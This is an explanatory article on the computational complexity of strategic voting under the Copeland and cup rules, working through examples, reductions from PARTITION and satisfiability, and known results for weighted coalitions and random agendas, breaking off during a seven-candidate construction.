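# Manipulating Copeland, Cup and Their Combinations: How Condorcet Status and the Agenda Decide

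## Pairwise majorities and the manipulation problem

A voting rule takes voters' ballots and returns a winner. Copeland and the cup both use only head-to-head comparisons between candidates. Copeland holds a round robin, and the cup holds a knockout. Under either rule, voters who know how everyone else will vote can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings. Economists and computer scientists call this manipulation, or strategic voting, and since the late 1980s they have studied how hard it is to find false ballots that work, as well as whether any exist.

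### Ballots and pairwise contests

Each voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. For two candidates i and j, N(i,j) is the number of voters who rank i above j, or their total weight if some ballots count for more than others. Candidate i beats j in their pairwise contest if N(i,j) is larger than N(j,i). A voter who ranks three candidates therefore votes in three contests, but these votes are not independent, because anyone who ranks c above b and b above a must also rank c above a.

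Take three voters and three candidates:

- Voter 1: a > c > b
- Voter 2: c > b > a
- Voter 3: b > a > c

Voters 1 and 3 put a above c, so a beats c by two to one. Voters 1 and 2 put c above b, and voters 2 and 3 put b above a, so c beats b and b beats a by the same margin. These results form a majority cycle, although no single voter has circular preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet described this possibility in his *Essay* of 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he also argued in that work for deciding elections by pairwise majorities.

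If voter 1 now swaps a and c and reports c > a > b, only the contest between a and c can change, because the two were adjacent in that voter's ranking. Candidate c now beats a by two to one and still beats b, so c wins every pairwise contest and is the Condorcet winner. Candidate a loses to both others and is the Condorcet loser. An election can have at most one of each, because two Condorcet winners would have to beat each other.

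Three pairwise contests without ties can come out in eight ways. Two are cycles, and the other six rank the candidates in order, with a Condorcet winner at the top and a Condorcet loser at the bottom. Candidate c beats both rivals in two of the eight patterns, loses to both in two, and wins one contest and loses the other in four. In those four, let a be the rival who beats c and b the rival c beats. Then a is the Condorcet winner if a beats b, and otherwise the three candidates form a cycle.

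### Copeland and the cup

The Copeland rule elects the candidate with the best record in pairwise contests. Narodytska, Walsh and Xia (2012), in *Combining Voting Rules Together*, give a candidate one point for each contest won. Other authors also subtract losses, which produces the same ranking if no contest is tied. They differ on how to score ties. In the three-voter cycle every candidate has one win, so the rule needs a tie-break. After voter 1's swap, c has two wins, b has one and a has none.

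The cup runs the contests as a knockout. Its agenda is a binary tree with one candidate on each leaf. The winner of each match moves up to the next branching point, and the candidate who reaches the root wins the election. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, require the tree to be balanced, meaning that no candidate enters more than one round later than another. Every agenda for three candidates is balanced. Voters submit their rankings before the first match and cannot revise them afterwards.

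With three candidates, agendas differ only in who waits for the final, so there are three. The notation ((a,b),c) means that a meets b and the winner meets c. The table applies each agenda to the three-voter cycle.

| Agenda | First match | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((a,b),c) | b beats a | c beats b | c |
| ((a,c),b) | a beats c | b beats a | b |
| ((b,c),a) | c beats b | a beats c | a |

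When three candidates form a majority cycle, the same ballots can elect any of them under the cup rule, depending on the agenda. The candidate who sits out the first round wins, because the winner of that round is the rival it beats. A Condorcet winner, if one exists, wins the cup under every agenda and also has the highest Copeland score. A Condorcet loser cannot win under either rule, because it has no pairwise wins to count towards its Copeland score and a cup winner must win at least the final.

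### Why a false ballot can pay

If the three voters use the agenda ((a,c),b) and vote sincerely, the winner is b, voter 1's last choice. If voter 1 instead reports c > a > b, c beats a in the first match and b in the final, so voter 1 gets their second choice. Voter 1 cannot make their first choice, a, win, because a would have to beat b in the final and voters 2 and 3 both prefer b to a.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that always choose a single winner without using chance, when there are three or more candidates and voters may hold any preferences. Every such rule has at least one of three defects: one fixed voter dictates the result, some candidate cannot win whatever the ballots, or in some election a voter gains by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved it independently. Copeland with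 a fixed tie-break and the cup have no dictator and allow any candidate to win, so both are open to manipulation. The theorem shows that a vulnerable election exists, but not how common such elections are or how to find the profitable ballot.

Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons for wanting less manipulation in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, though they use the word as a technical term without blame, and some economists see little harm in the practice. A widely liked candidate can lose merely because everybody expects it to. Well-informed voters gain influence over the rest. Even if everyone manipulates equally well, the effort is wasted.

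One way around the theorem is to restrict preferences. If all voters judge candidates by their distance along a single left-right line, electing the median voter's favourite gives no voter a reason to lie, but an election designer cannot make real opinions fit the line. Another way is to use chance, such as electing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. Conitzer and colleagues object that a rule needs almost that much randomness to be safe from manipulation.

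Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed a different kind of protection. A rule may be manipulable in principle but safe in practice if voters cannot find the manipulation in a reasonable time, even when they know all the other ballots. They wanted a rule that makes the winner easy to compute and a manipulation hard to find, and they showed that Copeland with a particular tie-break is such a rule. They also showed that a single voter can manipulate many familiar rules, including plain Copeland, with little computation. The protection therefore depends on the details of the rule, and researchers have had to look for it case by case.

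### The manipulation problem

Comparing rules in this way requires an exact question. Narodytska and colleagues state it as follows, with a coalition in place of the single voter.

The input to the manipulation problem consists of a voting rule, including the agenda if it is a cup; the ballots and weights of all voters outside the coalition; the weights of the coalition's n members; and a preferred candidate c.

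*Question:* can the members choose their n ballots so that c wins?

A member with weight 5 casts five identical ballots. The problem ignores the members' true preferences, so any set of coalition ballots that elects c is a manipulation, even if the ballots are sincere. This loses no generality, because a coalition can find its best achievable result by solving the problem for each candidate in turn, which multiplies the work by at most the number of candidates.

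Authors differ on what counts as success when c ties for first place. Narodytska and colleagues adopt the co-winner goal, breaking all ties in favour of c so that a share of first place is enough. Conitzer and colleagues adopt the unique-winner goal, under which c must finish first alone.

The assumption that the coalition knows every other ballot is unrealistic. Conitzer and colleagues defend it by arguing that certainty is a special case of any model of uncertainty, so a problem that is hard with full information stays hard with less. This defence works only for hardness results, since a fast method that needs every ballot may be of little use to a coalition that has only opinion polls.

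### What counts as hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. For an input of size 100, a cubic algorithm takes about a million steps, while an exponential algorithm might take 2^100, which is more than 10^30. Computer scientists consider a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

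NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. The manipulation problem is in NP for any voting rule whose winner can be computed in polynomial time, because the coalition's ballots serve as the proof and can be checked by computing the winner. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Every problem in NP can be translated into each of them in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of NP. To show that a new problem is this hard, researchers translate a known NP-complete problem into it, which is called a reduction.

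Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, notes that this question, known as P versus NP, has been without a proof since 1971. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports the November 2026 proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, and an Oxford researcher's view that the original problem still needs new methods. Hardness results about voting therefore depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. If it is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-complete manipulation problem for every election, but the problem may still be easy for most elections that people actually hold.

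PARTITION is the NP-complete problem that matters most for weighted voting. The problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers with sum 2K can be divided into two groups that each sum to K. This is possible for 7, 6, 5 and 4, since 7 + 4 = 6 + 5, but not for 8, 7, 5 and 2, which also sum to 22, because the closest split is 10 and 12. Trial and error works for short lists like these, but each additional number doubles the number of possible splits. Richard Karp proved the problem NP-complete in 1972.

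### Why weights matter

When the members of a coalition all have equal weight and the number of candidates is small, manipulation cannot be hard in this sense. Conitzer and colleagues show this by counting the coalition's possible joint ballots. With m candidates there are m! possible rankings, or six for three candidates. Since the n members are interchangeable, the result depends only on how many of them cast each ranking, and each of those m! numbers lies between 0 and n. The coalition therefore has at most (n+1)^(m!) distinct joint ballots. For a fixed m this bound is polynomial in n, so the coalition can try every joint ballot and count the votes each time.

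The bound is loose because the m! numbers must also add up to n. Conitzer and Walsh give the exact count, which for three candidates is the binomial coefficient "n + 5 choose 5". The last column of the table shows how many possibilities the coalition would face if it also mattered who cast which ballot.

| Coalition size n | Bound (n+1)^6 | Exact number of joint ballots | Assignments of rankings to members, 6^n |
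|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,771,561 | 3,003 | about 6 × 10^7 |
| 50 | about 1.8 × 10^10 | 3,478,761 | about 8 × 10^38 |
| 100 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | 96,560,646 | about 7 × 10^77 |

Polynomial time is a weak guarantee of speed, since the exponent is already 24 with four candidates. With three, though, an ordinary computer can run the search.

The argument fails when voters have unequal weights. Suppose one member has weight 3 and another has weight 1, and one must vote c > a > b while the other votes c > b > a. If the heavier member casts the ballot that ranks a over b, a gains two votes on b; if the two exchange ballots, a loses two. The number of members behind each ranking no longer determines the result, and the count moves towards the last column of the table. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) gives shareholder meetings and elected assemblies as examples of weighted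 electorates, and a party that votes as a bloc acts as one voter with a large weight.

A faster method might exist even though the count fails, so proving the problem hard requires a reduction. Conitzer and Walsh give a short one for the veto rule, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places. Suppose the list is 7, 6, 5, 4, with sum 22. One outside voter of weight 21 ranks c last, and the coalition has four members whose weights are twice the listed numbers: 14, 12, 10 and 8. To elect c, the coalition must give a and b more than 21 in last-place weight each. Its total weight is 44, so each must get exactly 22. If the members of weight 14 and 8 rank a last and the other two rank b last, c wins. With the list 8, 7, 5, 2, the weights are 16, 14, 10 and 4. The best split is 20 against 24, and the rival with 20 finishes ahead of c. The coalition can succeed exactly when the original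 list can be split into two parts with equal sums, so a fast algorithm for manipulating veto would also solve PARTITION.

Hardness of this kind requires weights that are large as well as unequal. A simple method for solving PARTITION is to go through the numbers and keep a list of every total reachable so far. The list never has more than 2K + 1 entries, so parties with a few hundred seats in total could finish the calculation immediately. The method becomes slow only when the weights have many digits, because each extra digit makes the list about ten times longer. Conitzer and Walsh therefore describe the veto result as a weak form of NP-hardness.

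Some rules stay easy to manipulate whatever the weights. Conitzer and colleagues prove several such cases by showing that if a coalition can manipulate the election, it can do so with all members casting the same ballot. The coalition then acts as a single voter with the combined weight, and with three candidates it has six ballots to test. Under Copeland and the cup, it needs to test only the two that rank c first, because raising c can only help c in its own contests and doesn't affect the contest between a and b.

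## The Copeland rule on its own

Whether a coalition can rely on identical ballots under Copeland depends on how many points a tied contest is worth and whether c may share first place. In some versions of the problem, the coalition must make a and b tie, which is as hard as PARTITION when the weights are unequal.

### What a tie is worth

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2008), in *Copeland Voting*, describe the value of a tie by a parameter α, a rational number from 0 to 1. The Copeland-α score of candidate i is

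score(i) = (contests i wins) + α × (contests i ties),

and the candidates with the highest score win. Under Copeland-0 a tie is worth nothing, and under Copeland-1 it is worth as much as a win. Copeland-1 also goes by the name of Llull voting, after the medieval Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull. Faliszewski and colleagues think that Copeland himself had α = 1/2 in mind, but they could not find a copy of his manuscript to check.

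Conitzer and colleagues instead give +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. This is Copeland-1/2 on a different scale. With m candidates, each takes part in m − 1 contests, so a candidate's losses equal m − 1 minus its wins and ties. Therefore

wins − losses = 2 × (wins + ½ × ties) − (m − 1).

Doubling every score and then subtracting the same number from each leaves the ranking unchanged.

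With three candidates, α affects the winners in only two kinds of election. If a beats b, b beats c, and a and c tie, the scores are 1 + α for a, 1 for b and α for c. Candidate a wins alone unless α = 0, in which case a and b share first place. If a beats c, and b ties with both, a scores 1 + α and b scores 2α, so a wins alone unless α = 1. The winners are therefore the same for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

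Once there are four candidates, the winner can depend on whether α is above or below 1/2. Suppose a beats c and d but loses to b, and all the other contests are ties. Then a has 2 points, b has 1 + 2α, and c and d have 2α each, so a wins if α is below 1/2 and b wins if it is above.

### One manipulator

A single voter can manipulate Copeland with the greedy algorithm that Bartholdi and colleagues published in 1989. The voter puts c first, then fills each following place with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking c. If at some place no remaining candidate fits, the voter cannot make c win.

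Suppose two outside voters cast these ballots:

- a > c > b > d
- b > a > c > d

Candidate a beats c and d by two votes to none, b and c each beat d by the same margin, and b ties with both a and c. A third voter who wants c to win ranks c first, so c now beats b. This gives c two wins and one loss, however the voter ranks the other candidates. The voter ranks them as follows.

| Place | Candidate tried | Wins in that place | Decision |
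|---|---|---|---|
| Second | a | 3 (over b, c, d) | Reject: more than c's 2 |
| Second | b | 2 (over a, d) | Accept |
| Third | a | 2 (over c, d) | Accept |
| Fourth | d | 0 | Accept |

The ballot c > b > a > d gives a, b and c two wins each, so c shares first place. To make c win alone, the voter must also reject any candidate who would tie with c. Candidate d can take second place, but in third place a would have three wins and b would have two. Neither can go there, so c cannot win alone.

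The algorithm works because the voter can calculate a candidate's score before ordering the candidates below it. The score depends only on which candidates are below that candidate on the ballot, and adding more of them never lowers it. Suppose the voter gets stuck although some other ballot would elect c. Let u be the unplaced candidate ranked highest on that successful ballot. That ballot ranks u above all the other unplaced candidates and perhaps some placed ones. If the voter put u in the next free place, u would be above only the other unplaced candidates, so its score would be no higher than on the successful ballot, where it did not overtake c. Since c is now first, c's score is at least as high as it was on that ballot. The voter could therefore have placed u, which contradicts the assumption that the voter was stuck.

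With m candidates, the voter makes at most m² tests. For 20 candidates, that is at most 400 tests, compared with about 2.4 × 10^18 possible ballots.

The method relies on knowing the outside ballots in full. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) considers a single voter who does not know how the others rank certain pairs of candidates and wants a ballot that elects c however they rank them. This problem is co-NP-hard for every α, even with at most ten unknown pairs per ballot, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP.

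### Second-order Copeland

Bartholdi and colleagues proved that second-order Copeland is hard for a single voter to manipulate. The rule differs from plain Copeland only in its tie-break. If several candidates share the highest Copeland score, it elects the one whose defeated opponents have the largest total score, so beating strong opponents counts for more. Bartholdi and colleagues found the same tie-break, or a close variant, in the rules of the international and United States chess federations. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) adds the National Football League to these examples.

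The greedy algorithm fails here because the order of the lower candidates can change the scores of those above them, so the voter can't fill one place on the ballot without considering the rest. Suppose x and y tie on the other voters' ballots and the voter ranks both below c. Putting x above y gives x another win, which also improves the tie-break score of every candidate who beats x.

Bartholdi and colleagues prove NP-completeness by reduction from a logic problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "X or not-Y or Z", where each clause contains three different variables and each variable appears in four clauses. The question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

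The corresponding election has a candidate for each clause and two for each variable, X and not-X. On the outside ballots, X and not-X tie, and every other contest has a margin of two votes, so one voter can't change its result. Candidate c and all the clause candidates share the highest Copeland score, but each clause candidate is three points behind c on the tie-break. A clause candidate beats only the three variable candidates that appear in its clause, so it catches up with c only if all three win their tied contests.

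The voter decides each contest between X and not-X by ranking one above the other. If the loser of each contest counts as true, c stays ahead of a clause candidate exactly when that clause contains a true literal. The voter can therefore make c the only winner exactly when some assignment of values makes every clause true. With n variables, there are 2^n possible assignments.

### Weighted coalitions and three candidates

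Now let the coalition have several members with unequal weights that add up to K. Conitzer and colleagues analyse three candidates with α = 1/2 and the unique-winner goal. In their analysis, a and b are the two rivals, and either may beat c. Let D(a,c) be the weight of the outside ballots ranking a above c minus the weight of those ranking c above a. When all coalition members rank c first, c's lead over a becomes K − D(a,c). There are four cases.

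| Outside leads | c's contests | Can c win alone? | Ballot for every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(a,c) < K and D(b,c) < K | Beats both | Yes | c > a > b or c > b > a |
| D(a,c) < K and D(b,c) = K | Beats a, ties b | Yes, if D(b,a) ≤ K | c > a > b |
| D(a,c) = K and D(b,c) < K | Ties a, beats b | Yes, if D(a,b) ≤ K | c > b > a |
| Anything else | Loses at least one, or ties both | No | None |

When c beats a and ties b, c has a score of +1 (wins minus losses). Candidate b has 0 before its contest with a and would reach c's score by winning it. The coalition must therefore ensure that a at least ties b, and it does best by ranking a above b on every ballot. The third case is the same with a and b exchanged. In the last case c has at most 0 points. The three scores always add up to zero, because each win adds 1 to one candidate's score and subtracts 1 from another's, so at least one rival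 has at least as many points as c.

As an example of the second case, suppose outside voters with total weight 2 vote b > a > c, others with total weight 2 vote b > c > a, and one with weight 1 votes a > b > c. If all members of the coalition, which has total weight 5, vote c > a > b, then c ties with b at 5–5 and beats a by 7–3, while a beats b by 6–4, so c wins alone. If they all vote c > b > a, b beats a and shares first place with c.

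In each of these cases, either the contest between a and b does not matter or the coalition's members all want to help the same candidate as much as they can. The coalition never needs a precise result in that contest, so its members have no reason to vote differently from one another.

### A fourth candidate

With four candidates, the same problem is NP-complete. Conitzer and colleagues prove this with an election that c wins alone only if a and b tie. For the list 7, 6, 5 and 4, the coalition has four members with those weights. The weights sum to 2K = 22, where K is now half the coalition's weight, as in PARTITION. The outside ballots are as follows.

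| Weight | In general | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2K + 2 | c > a > b > d |
| 24 | 2K + 2 | d > c > b > a |
| 12 | K + 1 | a > b > d > c |
| 12 | K + 1 | b > a > d > c |

On these ballots c beats a and b, a and b both beat d, and d beats c. All five results are 48–24, a margin of 24, so the coalition, with a total weight of 22, cannot overturn any of them. Candidates a and b tie at 36–36.

Candidate c therefore finishes with two wins and a loss, or +1, and d finishes with −1. Candidates a and b each have one win and one loss before their own contest. If either wins it, that candidate also reaches +1 and c no longer wins alone. The coalition must therefore keep a and b tied by splitting into two groups of total weight 11, one ranking a above b and the other ranking b above a. The members of weight 7 and 4 can form one group and those of weight 6 and 5 the other. With the same outside ballots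 but coalition weights of 8, 7, 5 and 2, the manipulation fails because these weights have no equal split.

This construction works only for the unique-winner goal, because c shares first place even if a or b wins the contest between them. It works for any α below 1, not just α = 1/2. If a and b tie, they have 1 + α points each and c has 2, so c wins alone.

Keeping a disliked candidate h from winning is much easier. Conitzer and colleagues show that for each other candidate x, the coalition needs to test only one ballot, with x first and h last. No other ballots can give x a higher score or h a lower one, so if h wins in every test, the coalition cannot prevent h from winning. This takes m − 1 tests for m candidates, whatever the voters' weights.

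### Sharing first place and winning alone

Manipulation is already hard with three candidates if the goal or the value of a tie changes. Faliszewski and colleagues give the complexity of weighted manipulation for every combination of goal and tie value.

| Goal for c | α = 0 | 0 < α < 1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-winner | NP-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Unique winner | NP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial |

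Counting points explains the pattern. Once every coalition member ranks c first, the coalition can influence only the contest between a and b. The next table shows which result the coalition needs in that contest, depending on c's results against a and b.

| c's own contests | For c to be a co-winner | For c to win alone |
|---|---|---|
| Beats both | Any result | Any result |
| Beats a, ties b | Any result | α = 0: an exact tie; 0 < α < 1: b does not beat a; α = 1: a beats b |
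| Ties both | α < 1: an exact tie; α = 1: any result | Impossible |
| Beats b, loses to a | α = 0: a does not beat b; α > 0: b beats a | Impossible |
| Loses one, ties or loses the other | Impossible | Impossible |

Only two entries require an exact tie, and they account for all three NP-complete results. In every other case where c can win, identical ballots are enough.

The hard co-winner case arises when c ties with both rivals. Faliszewski and colleagues omitted the proof for lack of space, but Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra give one for a more general setting in *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties*. With strict rankings, suppose the coalition's weights are the list 7, 6, 5 and 4, which sums to 22. Two outside voters, each of weight 11, vote a > b > c and b > a > c. If all coalition members rank c first, c ties with each rival at 22–22 and has 2α points. Otherwise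 c loses to at least one rival. If a beats b, a has 1 + α points, which is more than 2α whenever α is below 1, and the same holds for b if b beats a. So c can share first place only if a and b tie, which requires the coalition to split into 11 and 11. The problem is no longer hard at α = 1, because c already has the maximum of 2 points, or when a run-off combines Copeland with a cup and c wins all ties.

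For the unique-winner goal at α = 0, Faliszewski and colleagues change one outside ballot, so the two voters of weight 11 now vote a > c > b and b > a > c. If every coalition member ranks c first, c beats b by 33–11 and ties with a, which gives c 1 point. If a or b beat the other, the winner would also have 1 point, so the coalition must again split its weight equally between them to make them tie.

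Both constructions assume that members cannot rank two candidates as equal. If they could, they would all rank c first and a and b equal second, which would preserve the tie between a and b without any calculation. *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014) conjectured that the three-candidate problem stays hard even when equal rankings are allowed. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved this for the co-winner goal and every α below 1, using an election in which a starts ahead of b. The coalition must cancel that lead exactly by choosing which members rank b above a, which rank a above b and which rank them as equal. Deciding whether this is possible is again NP-complete.

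Weighted manipulation stays easy with slightly more candidates under Copeland-1 than under the other versions. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra cite a 2012 proof that the four-candidate problem can be solved in polynomial time for both goals. The question was still open for larger fixed numbers of candidates when they wrote.

### Two voters of equal weight

Manipulation can be hard even without weights if the number of candidates can grow. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that manipulation by two voters of equal weight is NP-complete for every rational α strictly between 0 and 1, except 1/2. Copeland was the first rule shown to be easy for one voter to manipulate but hard for a coalition of fixed size.

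Two voters can turn a two-vote defeat into a tie by both ranking the loser above the winner. The winner then loses 1 − α points and the loser gains α. For α below 1/2, Faliszewski and colleagues use this to encode the problem of choosing k sets from a collection of n three-element sets so that each of 3k elements is in exactly one chosen set. Each set becomes a candidate 3 − 3α points ahead of c. To bring it down to c's level, the two voters must turn three of its wins into ties. They can do this in its contests with its three elements, which are also candidates, or with extra candidates added for the purpose.

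An element candidate can gain only α points before overtaking c, so it can take part in only one such tie. Each set that uses the extra candidates gives α points to another candidate, who can receive them from at most n − k sets. At least k sets must therefore tie with all three of their elements. Since there are only 3k elements and each can tie only once, those sets form an exact cover.

A contest between two candidates awards 1 point in total if one of them wins and 2α if they tie. Creating ties therefore lowers the total number of points in the election if α is below 1/2 and raises it if α is above 1/2. Faliszewski and colleagues needed a separate proof for α above 1/2, and neither proof works at exactly 1/2, where ties don't change the total.

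The same three researchers proved in 2010 that the problem is NP-complete for α = 0 and α = 1. The case α = 1/2, which is the original wins-minus-losses rule, was still open in 2017, and no proof in either direction seems to have appeared since. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* and the thesis *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) both exclude it from their statements of the known results. A table by Conitzer and Walsh lists it as polynomial, but of the two works they cite for Copeland, one proves this only for a fixed number of candidates and the other names α = 1/2 as an open problem.

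If voters may report circular preferences, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, the problem is solvable in polynomial time at α = 0, 1/2 and 1 and NP-complete at every other value, according to Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra. At 0 and 1, the difficulty therefore comes entirely from having to fit the desired pairwise votes into a ranking. The same may be true at 1/2, but this result does not settle it.

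### Breaking ties at random

Many real elections settle a tie for first place by drawing lots. The coalition then wants to know whether it can give c at least a chosen probability of winning. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ties Matter* that when the draw is among the tied candidates, this question includes both the unique-winner and the co-winner problem, because c is certain to win exactly when it is the unique winner and has some chance exactly when it is a co-winner. Weighted manipulation with three candidates is therefore NP-hard under a random draw for every α below 1, including the values for which the unique-winner goal is easy.

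Conitzer and Walsh report a 2011 result by Obraztsova and Elkind that, when ties are broken by a random draw, finding the vote with the best expected outcome in a Copeland election is NP-hard even for a single voter. The greedy algorithm determines whether c can share first place, but doesn't account for how many candidates c would share it with. In the four-candidate example above, c ties with two others and has a one in three chance of winning.

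Tie-breaking also affects how often manipulation succeeds. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) calculates a critical level for the concentration of voters' opinions. For Copeland with three candidates, this level ranges from 0 to 1/4, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

Another method is to draw one of the ballots at random and elect whichever tied candidate it ranks highest. Aziz and colleagues list Debian and Wikimedia among the organisations that use this tie-break, as part of a different voting rule. Suppose half the voters rank a > b > c and the other half c > b > a. Every pairwise contest is a tie, so all three candidates have the same Copeland score. Drawing a candidate at random gives each a 1/3 chance of winning, while drawing a ballot gives a and c a 1/2 chance each and b no chance.

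Breaking ties by drawing a ballot does not help a coalition in the hard co-winner case. If its members have weights 7, 6, 5 and 4, they can split equally and make all three candidates tie. The coalition casts half of the total weight of 44 and ranks c first, so c wins the draw with probability 1/2 if each ballot's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight. If the weights are 8, 7, 5 and 2, no equal split exists, so c never reaches the draw and cannot win.

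## The cup with a known agenda and with a random draw

A cup with m candidates holds only m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 possible pairwise contests. A coalition that knows the agenda can find out in polynomial time whether it can elect c, for any number of candidates and any weights of its members. If officials draw the agenda at random after the vote, the problem becomes NP-complete once there are seven candidates.

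### Listing the possible winners

Conitzer and Sandholm first stated the algorithm for a known agenda in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* in 2002. It works up the tree from the leaves, listing every candidate the coalition could make win each branch. The list for a leaf contains only the candidate placed there. Where two branches meet, a candidate from either list goes on the new list if it would beat at least one candidate on the other list when every coalition member ranks it above that opponent. The coalition can elect c exactly when c is on the list at the root.

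In one example, the agenda is ((a,b),(c,d)) and the coalition has total weight 3. On the ballots from outside the coalition, a leads b by 5, and a and d each lead c by 1.

| Match | Outside lead | What the coalition can do | Possible winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a by 5 | Reduce a's lead to 2 | a |
| c against d | d by 1 | Put c ahead by 2, or let d win | c, d |
| Final, a against c | a by 1 | Put c ahead by 2, or let a win | a, c |

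Candidate c is on the list of possible winners of the final, so the coalition can elect it. If all the members vote c > d > a > b, then c beats d by 2 and a beats b by 8 in the first round, and c beats a by 2 in the final. Without the coalition's votes, c would have lost to d.

In this election, any ballot that ranks c first works. This is no longer true if a leads b by 1 and c by 5, while b and d each lead c by 1. Candidate c can no longer beat a, but it can beat b, and the coalition can make b beat a by 2. The ballot c > d > b > a therefore elects c. The ballot c > d > a > b also ranks c first, but a then reaches the final and beats c by 2.

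### The merged ballot

To win a branch, a candidate must win its own half and beat the winner of the other half, so the lists include every possible winner. It is less obvious that everyone on the lists can win, because the ballots that make c win its half might conflict with the ballots that make h, an opponent c can beat, win the other half.

Conitzer and colleagues show that if the coalition can make c win its half with one set of ballots and h win the other half with another set, it can do both at once. Each member casts a merged ballot that ranks all the candidates in c's half first, in the order of the member's ballot from the first set, and then all those in h's half, in the order of the member's ballot from the second.

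Candidates from the same half keep their relative order, so the results before the final don't change. Candidates c and h meet in the final. Every coalition member ranks c above h, which is the most the coalition can do for c there, and the algorithm has already checked that this is enough for c to win.

The same merging works at every branching point. Repeating it from the leaves up produces a single ballot that all coalition members can cast, so only the coalition's total weight matters. The ballot ranks c first, then c's first opponent, then the candidates in the branch that supplies c's second opponent, and so on.

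Conitzer and colleagues give an upper bound of O(m³n) on the algorithm's running time for m candidates and n voters. Russell and Walsh (2009), in *Manipulating Tournaments in Cup and Round Robin Competitions*, point out that this bound is loose. Two candidates can meet at only one branching point, so the algorithm compares each pair at most once and reads the n ballots each time, which takes about m²n steps. With 16 candidates, the algorithm makes at most 120 comparisons, while a voter has about 2.1 × 10^13 possible rankings.

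A single run finds every candidate the coalition can elect and lists them at the root. The coalition can stop a disliked candidate from winning exactly when that list includes someone else.

### Why Copeland is harder

In the previous section's four-candidate election, c beats a and b, both of them beat d, and d beats c. The coalition can influence only the contest between a and b, and under Copeland c wins alone only if those two tie.

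The coalition has nothing to calculate under any of the cup's three balanced agendas. Under ((a,b),(c,d)), c loses its first match to d whatever the coalition does. Under the other two, c meets one of a and b in the first round and the other in the final, and wins.

More generally, each match in a cup either doesn't affect c or has one result that suits c, so the coalition never needs an exact tie. The results it wants also always fit into one ranking. Every candidate except the winner loses exactly once, so the matches connect the candidates without forming a loop, and the results can't form a cycle. Copeland counts every contest, including those that form loops, and a point that the coalition takes from one rival may go to another.

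Conitzer and Sandholm also consider elections in which some voters' ballots are unknown and could be any ranking. Candidate c then has some chance of winning exactly when a coalition of those voters could elect c. Determining whether c has any chance is therefore NP-hard for Copeland and the other rules in their paper. For the cup with a known agenda, this can be determined in polynomial time from the lists of possible winners.

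### Drawing the agenda after the vote

In the randomized cup, voters submit their ballots first, and officials then assign the candidates to the leaves by lot, so no interested chair chooses the agenda. The coalition now wants to know whether it can make c win with probability greater than some number r.

With three candidates and no ties, c's probability of winning is 1 if it beats both rivals, 1/3 if the three form a cycle, and 0 otherwise. A coalition that can make c beat b but not a should therefore try to make b beat a.

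A fixed number of candidates allows only a fixed number of possible draws, so the coalition can calculate c's probability of winning under a given set of ballots by checking every draw. Choosing the ballots is harder. Conitzer and colleagues prove that with up to six candidates identical ballots are enough, so the coalition has to test at most the 120 rankings that put c first.

Their proof starts from any successful set of ballots and repeatedly swaps neighbouring candidates, which changes only the contest between those two. Moving c up can only help. Next, suppose a ballot ranks w, whom c beats, directly below u, who beats c. Moving w above u cannot hurt c, wherever the two might meet:

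- In the final, c is already out.
- In a semifinal, a win for u would put u in the final, where c would lose.
- In a quarterfinal, c can win the cup after a victory by u only if another candidate whom c beats then eliminates u. If w had won instead, c's opponent in the final would still be someone it beats.

All the members can therefore rank c first, then the candidates c beats, then those who beat c. They must still agree on an order within each group. With five rivals, the difficult case is when one group has three candidates and the other has two. The proof orders the three mainly by which candidates in the group of two they beat, and shows that the members never gain by disagreeing about this order.

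### Seven candidates and a cycle

With six rivals, c can beat three (x, y and z) and lose to the other three (d, e and f), and then the coalition may need a cycle. In the election that Conitzer and colleagues construct, the outside ballots settle every contest except the three among x, y and z.

| Candidate | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| c | x, y, z | d, e, f |
| d | c, e, y, z | f, x |
| e | c, f, x, z | d, y |
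| f | c, d, x, y | e, z |

A cup with seven candidates has three quarterfinals, and the remaining candidate gets a bye, going straight to the semifinals. Candidate c can win only if it never meets d, e or f. Without the bye, c must win three matches, so it must beat x, y and z itself. Those three then never meet one another, and the contests the coalition controls have no effect.

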